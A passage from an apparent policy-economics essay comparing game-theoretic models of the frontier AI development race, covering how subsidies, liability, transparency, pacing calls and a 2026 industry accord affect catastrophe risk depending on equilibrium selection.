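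In Polborn's example, merging ten players into two raises the risk from 2.6 to 6.7 percent if players always settle on the safest equilibrium, but leaves it at 50 percent if they always settle on the most reckless one. If the merger also helped the remaining players coordinate on the safest equilibrium, the risk could fall from 50 to 6.7 percent. The size and even the sign of the effect therefore depend on which equilibrium players settle on before and after the merger. But Polborn disagrees with the other models mostly because he assumes that the risk depends only on the least restrained player, and no theory of equilibrium selection can settle whether that is true of AI.

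Having only two firms in a market may also encourage predation. Besanko and colleagues note that a firm that drives out one of several rivals pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with the other survivors, so each firm would rather another did it. With only one rival, the aggressor keeps the whole benefit. Their argument is about prices, but it would apply equally to a developer that cut safety spending to drive out a rival.

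### Safety subsidies

In the single-rung race from the previous section, the effect of a subsidy depends on which equilibrium the labs are in. Safety costs a lab 2.5, but if the other lab isn't paying for it, paying gains the lab only 2.28. A subsidy of 0.25 lowers the cost to 2.25, which makes paying the better choice whatever the other lab does. In the bad equilibrium, where neither lab pays, the subsidy therefore cuts the chance of a disaster within ten periods from 64 percent to zero. In the good equilibrium, where both already pay, it only shifts part of the cost to the government. A modeller who had found only the good equilibrium would advise against the subsidy.

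Gan studies what happens when safety improves but the labs keep racing. If every lab has to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety instead of 5 percent, the labs raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 54 percent. That research share uses all their remaining computing power, and they would offset more of the safety gain if they could find more. Under a common pace, the same safety share would reduce the risk to 4 percent.

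Making safety research more productive has a similar effect. If it becomes 25 percent more productive, labs speed up, and the risk falls to 66 percent rather than the 63 percent it would reach at an unchanged research share. But labs can slow down instead. If safety research starts at three quarters of its baseline productivity, labs race at the 95 percent ceiling, and raising productivity to the baseline slows them to 50 percent. Risk falls in both cases, so Gan's equilibrium is a better guide to the direction of risk than to how labs will react.

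### Liability and prize sharing

Liability in Gan's model works differently from liability in the Safe/Unsafe race, because labs can adjust their speed gradually. Each of three labs normally counts only a third of the hazard its research adds. If each had to count all of it, research would fall from 50 to 3.1 percent of computing power and the risk from 75 to 33 percent. Ordinary lawsuits could not make labs count the full hazard of a catastrophe that destroyed every lab's assets, so a regulator would have to charge for the risk in advance.

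Removing the reward for arriving first would do even more. If each lab had an equal chance of winning the prize regardless of speed, research would fall to 0.33 percent and the risk to 12 percent. An agreement to share the prize equally would have the same effect on incentives in this model. Gan finds that removing the race for the prize closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common pace if this is the first change, but only 39 percent if labs already count the whole hazard. How much a policy reduces risk therefore depends on which other policies are already in place, even when the modeller follows only one equilibrium for each set of rules.

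How a law divides liability can also matter. In Choi and colleagues' example, making each developer pay in full removes the race to the bottom.

### Transparency about internal capabilities

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, revealing internal progress makes pacing easier to sustain but leaves racing as an equilibrium. Transparency therefore helps only if firms would choose to pace when they could, and the lag in seeing each other's progress is long enough to prevent it. If firms expect each other to race, they still race even when they can see each other's progress.

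Publishing the research itself would change the incentives much more. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so all labs work from the same frontier. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research affects the shared hazard and the shared arrival date in the same proportion. Each lab therefore wants the pace that is best for all of them, which is an average research share of 0.06 percent in the baseline.

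This game has many equilibria, because any division of the work that gives the right average is an equilibrium. Three labs could each contribute 0.06 percent, or one could contribute nearly 0.18 percent and the others almost nothing. The pace and the risk are the same in every case, so a policymaker would not need to know which equilibrium the labs will play. However, the result depends on the ideal conditions. Gan points out that real releases come with a delay, labs keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read whatever the labs publish.

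### Slowing down alone

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether a lab gains or loses by slowing down alone depends on whether its rival also slows after catching up. In Gan's model, labs keep their chosen speed throughout, so a lab considering slowing down needs to predict only how fast the others will choose to go. If one of three labs cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The risk then falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if all three adopted the same limit.

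Smaller acts of restraint have less predictable effects. If a lab in an equal race slows slightly, its rivals slow too if the prize is large, and speed up if it is small. With N labs, the threshold is a prize N(N − 2) times the value that a lab keeps without winning. Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize of three times that value, so it lies on the threshold, and the rivals don't respond at first. Gan considers only equilibria in which the remaining labs all choose the same share, so the results would not include an equilibrium in which one rival slowed and another sped up.

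### The 2026 calls to pace the frontier

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. In August the AI Futures Project proposed that independent assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government cap it. Amodei followed in September with his own call, which Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed.

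An enforceable government cap works regardless of which equilibrium firms would play without it. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, the cap lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Tools for checking on rivals are useful only if pacing is an equilibrium once firms can use them. An appeal from company leaders changes expectations but not payoffs, so it can work only if pacing is already an equilibrium and firms are racing because they don't trust one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such an appeal can work only if the level of danger is intermediate and the frontier hasn't already moved too far beyond what safety work can handle.

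Pacing may also be less effective if governments will accept only a short delay. If a common rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the best pace Gan finds takes 30 months instead of 69, and the risk is 47 percent instead of 6 percent.

Any agreement on speed would also require competitors to discuss how fast they develop their products. Gan notes that US antitrust guidance judges qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting by their effects, which could leave room for safety standards. But the model can't show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Critics such as Cory Doctorow and Ben Horowitz have warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents. Neither Gan nor Fudenberg and Koh can test that warning, because their models don't allow new firms to enter.

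### The White House Accord

Five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which dates from September 29, 2026. As Gan describes it, each company promises to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models and to set up an internal team to make sure these controls work. An independent auditor or evaluator and an independent board committee provide further oversight. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

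Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because each lab can still choose its research share and still gains as much as before by arriving early. The audits could lead labs to spend more on safety, but the earlier figures suggest this would have a limited effect, since even a fivefold increase in the safety share leaves a 54 percent risk while labs race. Making the Accord legally binding would not slow the race either, because the law would still not regulate speed. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work.

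Part of this conclusion doesn't depend on fixed research shares. If an agreement leaves the rewards for speed unchanged, labs that expect each other to race still have a reason to race. But the stronger claim, that the Accord *will* not slow them, holds only if there is no slower equilibrium they could move to. Gan's game largely excludes such an equilibrium because each lab chooses one research share for the whole period, and so can't make its restraint conditional on what the others do.

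In Gan's formulas, each lab's expected payoff is about 3.3 times as high under the common pace as in the race. But if two labs kept to the common pace, the third could get about 1.7 times as much again by secretly raising its research share to 3.1 percent. When labs choose only once, this temptation defeats a voluntary pledge. If labs could see one another's progress during those 69 months, a lab that cheated might set off a race in which every lab lost most of its expected payoff. Whether that threat would deter cheating depends on how quickly the other labs would notice and how much of a lead they could still recover. Gan acknowledges that dynamic strategies and observable leads could change the results, and leaves detection and response times to a companion paper.

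The Accord could therefore affect the race without limiting speed. Regular meetings might help companies coordinate, and outside evaluators might learn about internal progress, although the Accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, either change could help firms move from racing to pacing when racing and pacing are both equilibria.

Effective audits could also do harm in that model. In the earlier example, pacing is an equilibrium only if the hazard is at least 0.5, so it stops being one if better controls halve a constant hazard from 0.9 to 0.45. The table shows the chance of a disaster within one unit of time for two firms that start level at the safety threshold.

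| | Hazard 0.9 | Hazard 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 59% | 36% |
| Both pace | 0% | pacing is no longer an equilibrium |

The controls reduce the risk from 59 to 36 percent if the firms were racing anyway, but raise it from zero to 36 percent if the firms were pacing and then began to race. This danger arises only if the controls make it less risky to go beyond the threshold. Controls that instead sped up safety work would make pacing easier to sustain.

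### When a single equilibrium is enough

A defender of simpler models could reply that policymakers rarely need exact forecasts. They want to know whether a policy will make things better or worse, and computing one equilibrium may be enough to determine that correctly, even if others exist.

This is a good defence when a policy has the same effect in every equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh's comparison of racing and pacing comes close, because faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms can only favour pacing. A policymaker can therefore know the direction of their effect without knowing which equilibrium firms will play.

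The reply also works for small changes if firms have settled into a stable equilibrium and the modeller has computed that one. If controls reduce the hazard in the table from 0.9 to 0.8, pacing firms can continue to pace, and the risk for racing firms falls from 59 to 55 percent. At worst, the policy is harmless. It can do harm once the hazard falls below 0.5, because the pacing equilibrium then disappears. A modeller who has followed only the racing equilibrium would see the risk fall smoothly and would have no warning of this change. Large reforms are more likely than small ones to cross such a boundary, and most proposals for AI are meant to be large.

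An unstable equilibrium can give the wrong direction for a policy's effect, even when the policy change is small. Raising p from 0.60 to 0.70, which makes liability stricter, increases the appeal of Safe whatever the rival does. Yet in the mixed equilibrium of the Safe/Unsafe race, it lowers the chance that each firm is Safe from 68 to 40 percent. The chance falls only because a firm now needs less confidence that its rival will be Safe to be indifferent between the two actions. Firms that started near 68 percent would move towards mutual safety after the change, not down to 40 percent. A modeller who had found only the mixed equilibrium would wrongly conclude that stricter liability makes firms more reckless.

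The defence is weakest for claims that a policy cannot work. A single equilibrium with voluntary pacing shows that pacing is possible, but showing that it is impossible requires ruling it out in every equilibrium, including those in which firms respond to their rivals' past actions.
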